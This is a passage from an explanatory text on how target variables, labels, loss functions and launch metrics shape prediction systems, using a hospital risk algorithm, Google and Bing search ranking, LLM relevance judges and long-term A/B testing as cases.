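| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients. |

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with predictive accuracy, but it requires a comparison with something outside the model, such as blood tests.

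On discriminant validity, Jacobs and Wallach note that only 18% of the patients selected were Black, which they say contradicts expectations. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and so were over-represented among those selected. The comparison at equal levels of illness is much more convincing.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* takes a less favourable view of such tests, arguing that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and that the real fault is ethical. The first claim is plausible for a check that looks only at the overall correlation between cost and illness. The fuller set of tests exposes the problem, but only if someone has health data and compares groups. Jacobs and Wallach had the advantage of writing after Obermeyer and colleagues had made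 that comparison.

### Future cost, present need and benefit

Predicting illness instead of cost brings the target closer to need. But the programme's goal was to find the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the improved labels depend on the same assumption.

Two hypothetical patients are competing for one place in the programme. The first has kidney failure and already sees a specialist team at dialysis three times a week. The second has diabetes and high blood pressure, and keeps running out of medicine.

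| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost next year | $90,000 | $12,000 |
| Chronic conditions | 6 | 3 |
| Chance of an emergency admission without the programme | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of an emergency admission with the programme | 57% | 20% |

The first patient ranks higher on cost, illness and the risk of an emergency. But the programme reduces that patient's risk by 3 percentage points and the second patient's by 20. If the hospital gave 100 places to people like the first patient, it would prevent emergency admissions for about 3 of them, compared with about 20 if it gave the places to people like the second.

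Benefit is the difference between the last two rows, and no patient's record contains both, because each patient either joins the programme or doesn't. To estimate benefit, a hospital could offer places to some eligible patients at random and compare their outcomes with those of eligible patients who weren't offered one. Without an experiment, it needs assumptions about why some patients joined and others did not.

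Avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency and hospital care, is a partial substitute for need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Emergency and hospital costs therefore reflect what the programme can change better than total costs do, but predicting them still doesn't show which patients' emergencies a nurse could prevent.

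Some medical models predict benefit. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches to lung cancer screening. One predicts who will develop the disease, and the other how many years of life a person would gain from a scan. A frail person may have a high risk of cancer but few years to gain.

The second target, life-years gained, seems closer to what screening is for, but it can further disadvantage people who are already disadvantaged. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. A model that predicts life-years gained may therefore give them lower priority because of those conditions. Better data would not remove this problem, since the difference in life expectancy is real, so someone has to decide whether it should count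 against a patient.

### The objection to deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues see the hospital software as one example of a wider mistake. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and use the prediction to make decisions about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection.

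They make seven objections. Two are familiar from the hospital case: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the target may not match the construct. The others are that:

- the training data may differ from the people the system later judges;
- social outcomes are hard to predict;
- error rates can differ between groups in ways that technical fixes can't remove;
- people have little chance to contest a decision;
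- people change their behaviour to suit the measure.

Past treatment can also distort the training data. In one example, a model predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that relied on the prediction might stop giving them that care.

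Wang and colleagues conclude in their 2023 draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before use, but in the abstract of the 2024 version they write that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". For ImpactPro, they report concrete evidence of two flaws, the mismatched target and unrepresentative data, and partial or circumstantial evidence of the other five. This evidence justifies demanding answers from the developer, but it does not establish that every flaw is serious in this case.

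The decisions an algorithm replaces also rest on proxies. A doctor choosing patients for a programme can't observe future benefit either, and may rely on who attends often or who asks for help. A rule based on age or diagnosis is cruder still. Wang and colleagues discuss researchers who argue that officials seldom state their goals precisely or test whether their rules work, and that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. Critics can at least examine a written target variable. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the fault in the hospital software because its label was explicit.

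The enrolment figures give this reply some support. The patients the hospital enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, while an equal number chosen by the illness model would have had 7.6%. But these figures don't directly compare doctors' judgement with the model's predictions, because the doctors were working with the cost-based score and administrative rules also affected who could join.

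Wang and colleagues respond that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning, and that the public can understand and debate simple rules. Their example is the early Covid vaccine rollout in the United States, which put health workers and older people first. Officials considered risk, but they could also reward health workers for the dangers they had faced, which a model trained to predict deaths would not have taken into account.

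For programmes with too few places, they suggest a partial lottery, in which everyone above a minimum standard has an equal chance. Drawing names at random from among eligible patients would also let the hospital compare those who got a place with those who did not, and find out which kinds of patients the programme helps. The objection to prediction is therefore strongest against a system that ranks everyone by a proxy and never runs such a comparison.

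### Label choice since 2019

Researchers have since developed quicker ways to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies one method, AEquity, to the same three candidates: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 records, balanced by race and drawn from 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could run such a check before building a full model, but could compare only the labels it already has.

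Switching from cost to diagnoses could carry some of the original inequality into the new label. Coots and colleagues give the example of diabetes. If the label records only whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease, a model will underestimate risk in groups with less access to doctors. A blood test given to everyone in a survey avoids this. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the prediction of acute heart problems from electrocardiograms when labels exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test, the same problem that ended the coeliac project.

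There is less evidence of change in hospitals. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the manufacturer to build better health measures into a future version. In 2024 Coots and colleagues still described ranking patients by predicted cost as a common strategy, although their source for this was the 2019 study.

*Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?*, by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, describes a federal anti-discrimination rule due to apply to clinical algorithms from May 2025. Hospitals had no standard way to comply with such requirements. Cary and co-authors reviewed 109 articles on bias in clinical algorithms and found many proposed remedies but no agreement on a single best practice.

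## Web search: turning "relevant" into labels, a loss function and an order

The hospital software learned from bills that were created for other purposes. A search company has more control over its labels, because it can pay people to judge pages as well as record what searchers click. For both kinds of label, someone first has to decide what "relevant" means.

A relevant page might be one that is on the topic, is useful for the task, or satisfies the particular person searching. Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, illustrated the difference when he testified in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over Google's dominance in search. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), he says that last year's laptop reviews are on the topic but of little use to someone buying a laptop now, whereas a ten-year-old turkey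 recipe may be better than a new one. Someone who types "pizza" wants a restaurant nearby, not a famous one in Chicago. Someone who types "Bank of America" probably wants online banking if they are on a computer, but cash machines if they are on a phone.

A stranger can judge whether a page matches a query by reading both. Judging whether the page is useful requires guessing the searcher's task, and only the searcher knows whether the page was satisfying. Paid judges are therefore best at labeling whether a page matches the query. Clicks come from the searcher, but they are made before the searcher has read the page.

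### Paid judges

To collect ratings, a search engine samples queries, selects candidate pages for each and asks people to grade each query-page pair, usually on a scale. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) used a Yahoo collection graded from 0 to 4 and counted 3 and 4 as relevant. That cut-off is part of g, the rule that defines the target variable, just as the threshold of 500 was at CarCorp.

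Google had about 16,000 raters around the world in 2023. They had to study a public 160-page guideline document and pass a test on it. The document explains what counts as relevant and as a reliable source, and Nayak called it "our product spec". Google combines the ratings into an information satisfaction (IS) score from 0 to 100. To illustrate the scale for the judge, Nayak said that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

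Even with guidelines, raters disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two judges each call 30 of the same 100 pages relevant. They agree that 20 pages are relevant and 60 are irrelevant, so they agree 80% of the time. Two people who each picked 30 pages at random would agree about 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). So κ is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

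Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some reflects real differences between searchers. As Joachims and colleagues point out, a judge has to guess what all the people who typed a query were looking for. One judge may have the online bank in mind and another the cash machine. If one judge gives a page a 4 and the other gives it a 0, a model trained with squared loss will learn to predict 2, even though the page is exactly what half the searchers want. It would predict the same score for a page that both judges found mediocre.

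Ratings also depend on what the judges see. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) showed the court a 2020 document about two ways of comparing Google with Bing. In one, raters saw copies of whole results pages, and Google did much better because the Bing copies didn't take the user's location into account. In the other, both engines had the user's location, but only Bing's results included maps and listings.

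Nobody can grade every page for every query, so engineers send judges the most promising pages and usually treat ungraded pages as irrelevant. A new ranking method that finds good ungraded pages will then look worse than it is.

### Clicks and position bias

Clicks cost almost nothing to collect and come from people with a real need, but they also reflect where the engine put each result. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became a trial exhibit, describes an early Google signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second. It would still get more clicks because it was first, and using the signal would have kept it there. A Google engineer later changed the calculation to account for position.

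Joachims and colleagues give a general way of doing this. They assume that a searcher clicks on a result after examining it and finding it relevant:

P(click) = p × r

Here p, called the propensity, is the chance that a searcher examines that rank, and r is the chance that the page is relevant to that searcher. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each click by p, which gives p × r / p = r on average, so the effect of position cancels out.

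Suppose 1,200 people enter the same query and the engine always shows pages D, E and F in that order. All 1,200 look at the first result, 600 look at the second and 400 look at the third.

| Page | Rank | Chance of examination | Share who would find it relevant | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 30% | 360 | 360 |
| E | 2 | 1/2 | 40% | 240 | 480 |
| F | 3 | 1/3 | 50% | 200 | 600 |

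D gets the most raw clicks and F the fewest, which matches the order the engine already had. After weighting, a click on F counts three times as much as a click on D, and the order reverses. Dividing the last column by 1,200 recovers the true shares.

The same weights go into the loss. Joachims and colleagues use the sum of the ranks of the relevant results, so lower is better. With raw clicks, the order D, E, F has a loss of 360 × 1 + 240 × 2 + 200 × 3 = 1,440 and the order F, E, D has a loss of 1,760, so training would keep D, E, F, the worse order. With weighted clicks, D, E, F has a loss of 3,120 and F, E, D has a loss of 2,640, so training would choose F, E, D. Collecting more raw clicks would not change this, since they would come in the same proportions.

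Propensities are hard to estimate from ordinary click records, since the top results get more clicks partly because they are better. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) tries to remove this confounding statistically. Joachims and colleagues instead ran an experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with one from a random lower rank and compared how often people clicked the same article in each position. If 20% click an article at rank 1 and 5% click it at rank 4, people examine rank 4 a quarter as often as rank 1. Seven days of swaps were enough for a rough estimate.

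They then trained a ranker on 21 days of clicks and tested it by mixing its results with another ranker's and counting the clicks on each one's results. The new ranker beat the engine's hand-built formula on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on unweighted clicks, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. However, the engine was small, and the test also relied on clicks. In simulations based on the Yahoo grades, where the researchers knew which pages were relevant, the weighted method approached the results of training on all the human grades as clicks accumulated, while the unweighted method barely improved.

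In the simulations, the weighted method did worse than the unweighted one when there were few clicks. On the live engine, the smallest propensity was about 0.12, so one accidental click far down the list could count as much as eight at the top. Engineers can limit this effect by capping the weights.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. If attention is inversely proportional to rank, a click at rank 10 should count ten times as much as one at rank 1. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) estimated weights from the click rates at each rank and got 2.51 for rank 10. Joachims and colleagues found that correcting too little does less harm than correcting too much.

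### What weighting can't repair

The method works only if every relevant page has some chance of being examined. If F had been on a results page that nobody opened, it would have had no clicks to weight, however good it was. As Nayak told the court, "the only documents that get clicks are the ones that we surface". The engine has to either show a document like F to some searchers, at the risk of giving them a worse list, or predict its relevance from something other than clicks, such as the words it contains.

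New pages have a milder form of this problem. Clicks build up over time, so an old page can have more than a better page published this morning. Rare queries get few clicks, so a handful of stray ones can dominate. For those queries, Google relies more on models of language.

A more basic limit is that r depends on the assumption that people click on what is relevant. Joachims and colleagues show that, with enough data, mistaken clicks don't change which ranker is best as long as people click relevant pages more often than irrelevant ones. But they assume in their proof that every irrelevant page has the same chance of a mistaken click, which isn't true of clickbait such as page B in the first section. Weighting would accurately recover B's high click rate and rank B first.

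### The probability ranking principle

If the labels are good and a model can estimate the chance that each page is relevant, it seems obvious to sort pages by that chance. Stephen Robertson, a British information retrieval researcher, examined the reasons for this rule in 1977 and named it the probability ranking principle. It states that a system that ranks documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance, using all the data available to it, will serve its users as well as those data allow.

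The argument is based on swapping two pages. If a page with a 20% chance of being relevant is ranked above one with a 50% chance, swapping them increases the expected number of relevant pages seen by readers who stop between the two, and doesn't change it for other readers.

This needs accurate probabilities. It also assumes that a page's value to the searcher doesn't depend on which other pages they have read. Duplicates break that assumption. Suppose 60% of people who search for "Michael Jordan" want the basketball player and 40% want the computer scientist of the same name. The engine has two nearly identical pages about the player and one about the scientist.

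| First two results | Expected number of relevant pages | Chance that the searcher finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Player, player | 1.2 | 60% |
| Player, scientist | 1.0 | 100% |

The principle puts both pages about the player first because each has a 60% chance of being relevant. This maximises the expected number of relevant pages, but the second copy helps only people whom the first has already helped, and the other 40% find nothing. To give everyone at least one good result, an engine should choose each page for what it adds to those above it.

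Variety does not always improve results, though. In the notes of his 2025 call, Nayak contrasted "Michael Jordan" with the query "did the Holocaust occur", for which Google had reportedly once put a Holocaust denier's page first. Results for "Michael Jordan" should cover both of its meanings, but the Holocaust question has one correct answer, and a mixture of views would mislead people.

### Discounted cumulative gain

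To compare rankers, engineers need a number for the quality of a whole list. A common choice is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, which adds up the value of the pages and gives less credit to those further down:

DCG = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1)

where i is the rank and gain(i) is the value of the page there. The first four ranks have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. The gain can be the judge's grade g, or it can be 2^g − 1, which makes top grades worth much more. Suppose judges have given four pages the grades 3, 2, 2 and 0, and two rankers put them in different orders.

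| Grades from top to bottom | DCG with gain g | DCG with gain 2^g − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 2, 2 | 4.86 | 9.79 |
| 2, 3, 2, 0 | 4.89 | 8.92 |

For the first order, the second formula gives 7 × 1 + 0 × 0.63 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.43 = 9.79. This order has the best page on top and a useless one right below it, while the other has no useless page until the end. The two formulas disagree about which is better, even though the judges, pages and grades are identical. Someone has to decide how much better a 3 is than a 2, and the judges' grades don't contain the answer. (Engineers often divide DCG by its value for the best possible order, so that a perfect list scores 1. They call the result nDCG.)

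DCG also shares the ranking principle's weakness. It scores each page separately and adds up the scores, so an exact copy of a good page raises the total as much as a new good page would in the same place.

### Why training uses a different formula

Engineers can't directly train a model to maximise DCG. Training reduces the loss by slightly changing the numbers inside the model, which usually alters the pages' scores without altering their order. Because DCG depends only on the order, it stays the same until two pages swap places, then jumps. Between jumps, it doesn't indicate which changes would improve the ranking. Engineers therefore need a smooth loss that changes whenever the scores do, and such losses fall into three families.

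A pointwise loss, such as the squared loss in the first section, treats each page separately, so it can penalise a model for errors that don't affect the order. For two pages with grades 3 and 2, predictions of 2.4 and 2.5 put the pages in the wrong order but have a total squared error of only 0.61. Predictions of 5 and 4 get the order right, but the error is 8.

A pairwise loss looks at two pages for the same query, where page i deserves to be above page j. The pairwise logistic loss is

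loss = log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores and log is the natural logarithm. If the scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better page is ahead by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Only the difference in scores matters, so the predictions of 5 and 4 now do better than 2.4 and 2.5. Joachims and colleagues use a close relative, which is zero once the better page is ahead by 1 or more. They show that, added up over a clicked page's competitors, it can never be smaller than the number of pages above the clicked one. Reducing the loss therefore lowers a ceiling on that page's rank.

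A listwise loss is calculated from all the pages for a query at once. One common version turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, where page i's share is e^sᵢ divided by the sum of e^s over the list. The loss is minus the sum of the logarithms of the relevant pages' shares. *Feature-Enhanced Network* uses this version and multiplies each term in the sum by a propensity weight.

A model that ranked every page correctly would do well on all of these measures. Real models have to compromise, so the choice of loss affects which mistakes they make. Suppose a model can produce either of two orders for five pages, two of them relevant. In either order, the scores from top to bottom are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

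| Ranks of the relevant pages | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairwise logistic loss | Listwise loss | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 3 of 6 | 6.98 | 4.90 | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 of 6 | 4.06 | 3.90 | 1.13 |

The second order scores better on both losses, but the first scores better on DCG. The losses heavily penalise the relevant page at the bottom, whereas DCG gives most weight to the top positions. A searcher who wants one good answer is better off with the first order. Engineers can reduce this mismatch by weighting each pair of pages according to how much swapping them would change DCG, as Microsoft researchers did in LambdaRank.

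The substitution also changes what the scores mean. Adding 10 to every score leaves the pairwise and listwise losses unchanged, so a score from such a model isn't a probability. This doesn't matter for sorting a single list, but it does if engineers want to add the score to other predictions, as in the weighted sum of clicks and satisfied clicks in the first section. A pointwise loss is then often the better choice.

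None of the losses controls which features a model relies on. Shevchuk, Pérez Malla and Wissgott (2026), in *Bias Robustness of Genetic Multi-Criteria Sorting versus Learned Rankers under Proxy Skew*, trained rankers on accurate relevance labels for product searches. A product's review count was only weakly correlated with its relevance (about 0.25), but one pairwise ranker's order had a correlation of 0.87 with review count. They trained on only 50 queries and were promoting their own company's method, which relied much less on review counts. That method also scored lower on relevance, with an nDCG of 0.87 to 0.90, against 0.96 to 0.98 for the trained rankers.

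### What Google does with ratings and clicks

The trial showed in unusual detail how one large engine combines these pieces. For a typical query, Google retrieves tens of thousands of pages from an index of hundreds of billions. It uses quick calculations to reduce them to several hundred, then more elaborate models to choose the ten or so it shows. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak agreed under cross-examination that each matching page gets a score and that Google sorts the scores.

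Google uses clicks through a system called Navboost, essentially a large table of which results people clicked for which queries over the past 13 months. Until 2017 the table covered 18 months, and Google found no meaningful loss of quality when it shortened the period. Clicks are features here, but they also help to train models. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies after Google lost the case, describes a model called RankEmbed that learned from a sample of search records and raters' scores.

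Google built most of its signals more simply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), engineers usually take data such as page content, users' clicks and raters' labels, and fit a curve to them. They prefer this to a single large model because they can find and fix the part that has gone wrong. They can also use the raters' labels to correct the clicks. If pages with many clicks and low ratings are common, a curve fitted to the ratings will give those clicks less weight.

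Ratings are also Google's main measure of whether search is getting better. Nayak testified that live experiments can be "extremely misleading" about page quality. When Google makes small improvements in page quality, the results of these experiments tend to get slightly worse, partly because people still look for the clickbait that Google has moved down. In the 2025 notes, Nayak called clicks easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for the user's experience.

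The government argued that Google's huge supply of clicks gave it an unfair lead, so Google had a reason to play down their importance in this case. Judge Amit Mehta found that user data was "a critical input" at every stage of search, and that 13 months of Google's data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. This doesn't contradict Nayak, because clicks can be very valuable as evidence about which pages to consider and still be a bad target to maximise.

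Google tested its ratings against behaviour by comparing changes in the IS score with changes in how much people used search. It found that the two rose and fell together over the range it tried. Nayak described usage as a proxy for helpfulness. The result supports the ratings, though people may also search more when they can't find what they want.

### Language models as judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, and search engines have begun to get grades from large language models, which can read a query and a page and return a grade. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) report in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that Microsoft's Bing has used such grades alongside those of expert human judges since late 2022. Microsoft chose the wording of the model's instructions by checking which version produced grades that best matched feedback from real searchers. The model's grades matched that feedback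 substantially better than those of outside human judges. Language models could also grade many of the pages that engineers now treat as irrelevant because nobody has looked at them.

How well these grades match human ones depends on the set-up. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports agreement between 0.33 and 0.55 for models given no examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Larger models were not consistently better. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that agreement depended heavily on how the instructions described the searcher's need, and was lower for graded labels than for a simple yes or no. Human judges also disagree with one another. In one study that Balog and colleagues review, the larger models agreed with human judges on yes-or-no labels about as well as the judges agreed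 among themselves.

The models tend to overrate relevance. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that they consistently gave high grades to passages that did not meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. The grades could also shift with passage length and superficial matches in wording. Other researchers fooled most of the models they tried by inserting the query's words at random places in an irrelevant page, an old trick for climbing search rankings.

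A judge that overrates every ranker by the same amount can still show engineers which ranker is best. *Topic-Specific Classifiers* reports a similar case, in which the models applied different thresholds for counting a page as relevant but put the competing search systems in similar orders. Several other studies have found that models' rankings of systems closely match people's.

That match is less reassuring than it looks, because such studies usually compare dozens of systems of very different quality. An automatic judge can get the overall order nearly right by separating good systems from bad ones, but an engineer typically needs to choose between two good ones. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, whose objections Balog and colleagues discuss, found that automatic grades did not reliably identify the best systems. They also describe an entry to a public evaluation that was designed to score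 well with a known automatic judge. It ranked 5th by that judge's grades and 28th by human grades.

The most serious objection is that the ranker and the judge may make the same mistakes. Both estimate how relevant a page is to a query, and both may now be language models with similar training. If both overrate long pages, the ranker puts those pages at the top, the judge gives them high grades, and DCG goes up whether or not searchers are better off. Balog and colleagues tested for this on two public collections with human grades, and found that language-model judges significantly favoured rankers built on language models. The judges also had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems. The researchers found no sign of a bias towards AI-written text, although some earlier studies had.

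The problem becomes worse if engineers use the judge's grades both to train and to test the ranker. The test then can't reveal the judge's errors, as with the arrest records in the first section. Many of these studies used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so newer models may agree with people more closely, but using the same model's grades for training and testing would still hide whatever errors it makes.

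Bing's engineers regularly compare the model's grades with those of trained human assessors. This can reveal a preference for long pages that the model shares with the ranker, provided the assessors don't have it too. The comparison is most useful on pages where the ranker and the model agree but a human might not, and a random sample will contain few of these if such errors are rare. Engineers could look for them by sending assessors pages that the ranker and the model both rate highly but that searchers leave within seconds.

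## Bing: the measure that decides which version is launched

After training a new ranker with good labels and a suitable loss, engineers still have to decide whether it should replace the one already running. Most companies decide by running an A/B test and comparing the two versions on a launch metric. A deployed system therefore has two objectives, the loss that training minimises and the launch metric that people use to choose which version to keep.

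A company that trains its ranker on a good target can still reject the better ranker if its launch metric is poor. In the three-page example from the first section, a ranker trained on satisfied clicks puts page C on top. Page C satisfies more searchers there than page B would but gets half as many clicks, so a company that launches whichever version gets more clicks will reject this ranker.

Large companies constantly decide which version of a product to launch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. Managers also consider costs and other matters, but a bias in the launch metric affects all of these launch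 decisions in the same direction.

### A fault that looked like a success

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had two main long-term business goals: increasing its share of all searches and its revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so either measure would have favored launching the version with the bug.

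People who didn't find an answer had to search again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the ads now looked relevant compared with the results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

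queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters decide how many users each version gets, so the first factor, the number of users, can't show which version is better. The other two factors can move in opposite directions, as in these illustrative monthly figures.

| | Queries per session | Sessions per user | Queries per user |
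|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 2.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Poor results, first month | 2.25 | 9.8 | 22.1 |
| Poor results, some months later | 2.25 | 8.5 | 19.1 |

In the first month, queries per user rise by 10% even though people have already begun to visit less. Queries per user would not return to 20 until visits had fallen by 11%, to 8.9 a month, long after a two-week test had ended.

Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's launch metric, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session is harder to interpret, because a fall may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. A company should therefore try to reduce queries per session only if people still complete their tasks. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. Revenue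 could still count, provided that raising it did not reduce sessions per user.

Bing later made results worse for some users to test whether poor results drive people away, which the bug alone does not prove. According to the published account, which Sigerson and colleagues quote, these users put more effort into rephrasing their queries and "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently".

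### Why sessions per user is slow and insensitive

People change their habits gradually, and most changes to a search engine are too small to affect how often anyone visits. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (CV / d)²

where d is the proportional change to detect and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If CV is 1, a 2% fall in sessions per user needs 40,000 users in each group. A 0.2% fall, which is more like the effect of an ordinary improvement or mistake, needs 4 million.

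Running the test for longer doesn't make the result much more precise. The uncertainty in a measured percentage change is roughly proportional to CV/√n, and a longer test normally brings in more users, which reduces it. But the gap between frequent and occasional visitors widens as the weeks pass, so CV rises too. Kohavi and colleagues found that CV/√n changed by less than 10% over 31 days. For more precision, they had to put more users into the experiment each day.

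The effects can also outlast the experiment. After one 47-day test, the difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. Bing reused the same groups of users for new experiments, so the old bug could distort the results of unrelated tests.

### How often a short test misleads

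Short experiments appear more reliable than the Bing bug might suggest when a company compares the same measure at two dates. Kohavi and colleagues could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction because users had got used to the change. Netflix re-examined 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. The specialists at the 2026 workshop agreed that reversals are rare, and that the short-run effect on the long-run measure is often hard to beat as a forecast of the long-run effect.

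They also identified exceptions. One that matters a great deal for ranking is changes to signals of content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed from its ranking formula some of the terms that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown. After two years, it was less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant. Their time on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

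So the 95% figure should only partly reassure a team that wants to improve quality. It covers all kinds of changes at a subscription service, and two months may be too soon for a reversal like Facebook's to appear. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, partly because companies rarely pay for long experiments.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

Showing more ads brings in more money at once, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them. Google measured this slow effect directly. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) call it ads blindness, and they call the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness.

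A long A/B test alone can't measure what people learn from the ads they see. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the difference in clicks combines that learning with the immediate effect of having more ads on the page, which is larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google separated the two by showing both groups identical pages after the test. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw before.

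This gives a result only at the end, so Google added another group to track the change as it happened. Each day it drew a new random sample of users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. These users see the same ads that day as people who have had the new version for weeks, so comparing the two groups shows what the long-term users have learned so far.

Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 8% at first, so a two-week test would record a gain. If people are 10% less likely to click on any given ad after three months, revenue is then 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972 of its original level, a loss of about 3%.

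Google found that ad quality, meaning the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to, largely determined what people learned. The researchers used this finding to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available in a short test, and made its predictions part of the launch metric. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

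Each data point required a study of about three months, so the researchers had very few and kept the model simple. Even three months may be too short elsewhere. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) points out that listeners may need time to notice such a change, which is less obvious than a change in price.

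### The surrogate index

Most companies can't run a three-month study for every change. Medical researchers have a similar problem, so they sometimes use tumour size in place of survival and call the early measure a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2019) gives a method for combining several surrogates into one forecast of the long-term outcome.

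It uses two sets of data. The experiment records which version each person had (W), their characteristics (X) and their short-term behaviour (S), but not the long-term outcome (Y). Older records contain X, S and Y, but nothing about the new version. Analysts first use the older records to estimate the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term behaviour:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

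They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups' averages. In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each short-term measure by a weight taken from the older records and adding the results.

The method needs random assignment, or something equivalent, and two further assumptions. The key one is surrogacy, which means that among people with the same S and X, knowing which version they had gives no further information about Y. In other words, the version affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The other is comparability, which means that S and X predict Y in the same way in both sets of data.

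The Bing bug shows how surrogacy can fail. Suppose that in the older records, people who made one more query a week than others went on to make two more visits over the next six months, because keen users search more. A bug that adds half a query a week would then be predicted to add one visit over the same period. But a person who makes six queries because the results are bad is less likely to return than one who makes six because the results are good. The version of Bing therefore affects whether people return, even when the number of queries is the same. Adding a measure of failure, such as how often people immediately rephrase a query, would remove some of the error. Athey and colleagues similarly argue that, for clickbait ads, time spent on the advertiser's site helps to correct a forecast based on clicks alone.

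The researchers tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that time by 6.4 percentage points. They built the index from 13,725 people in three other places and gave it only the early results from Riverside.

| Data used | Short-term effect taken as the forecast | Surrogate index |
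|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 36 quarters (actual effect) | 6.4 points | – |

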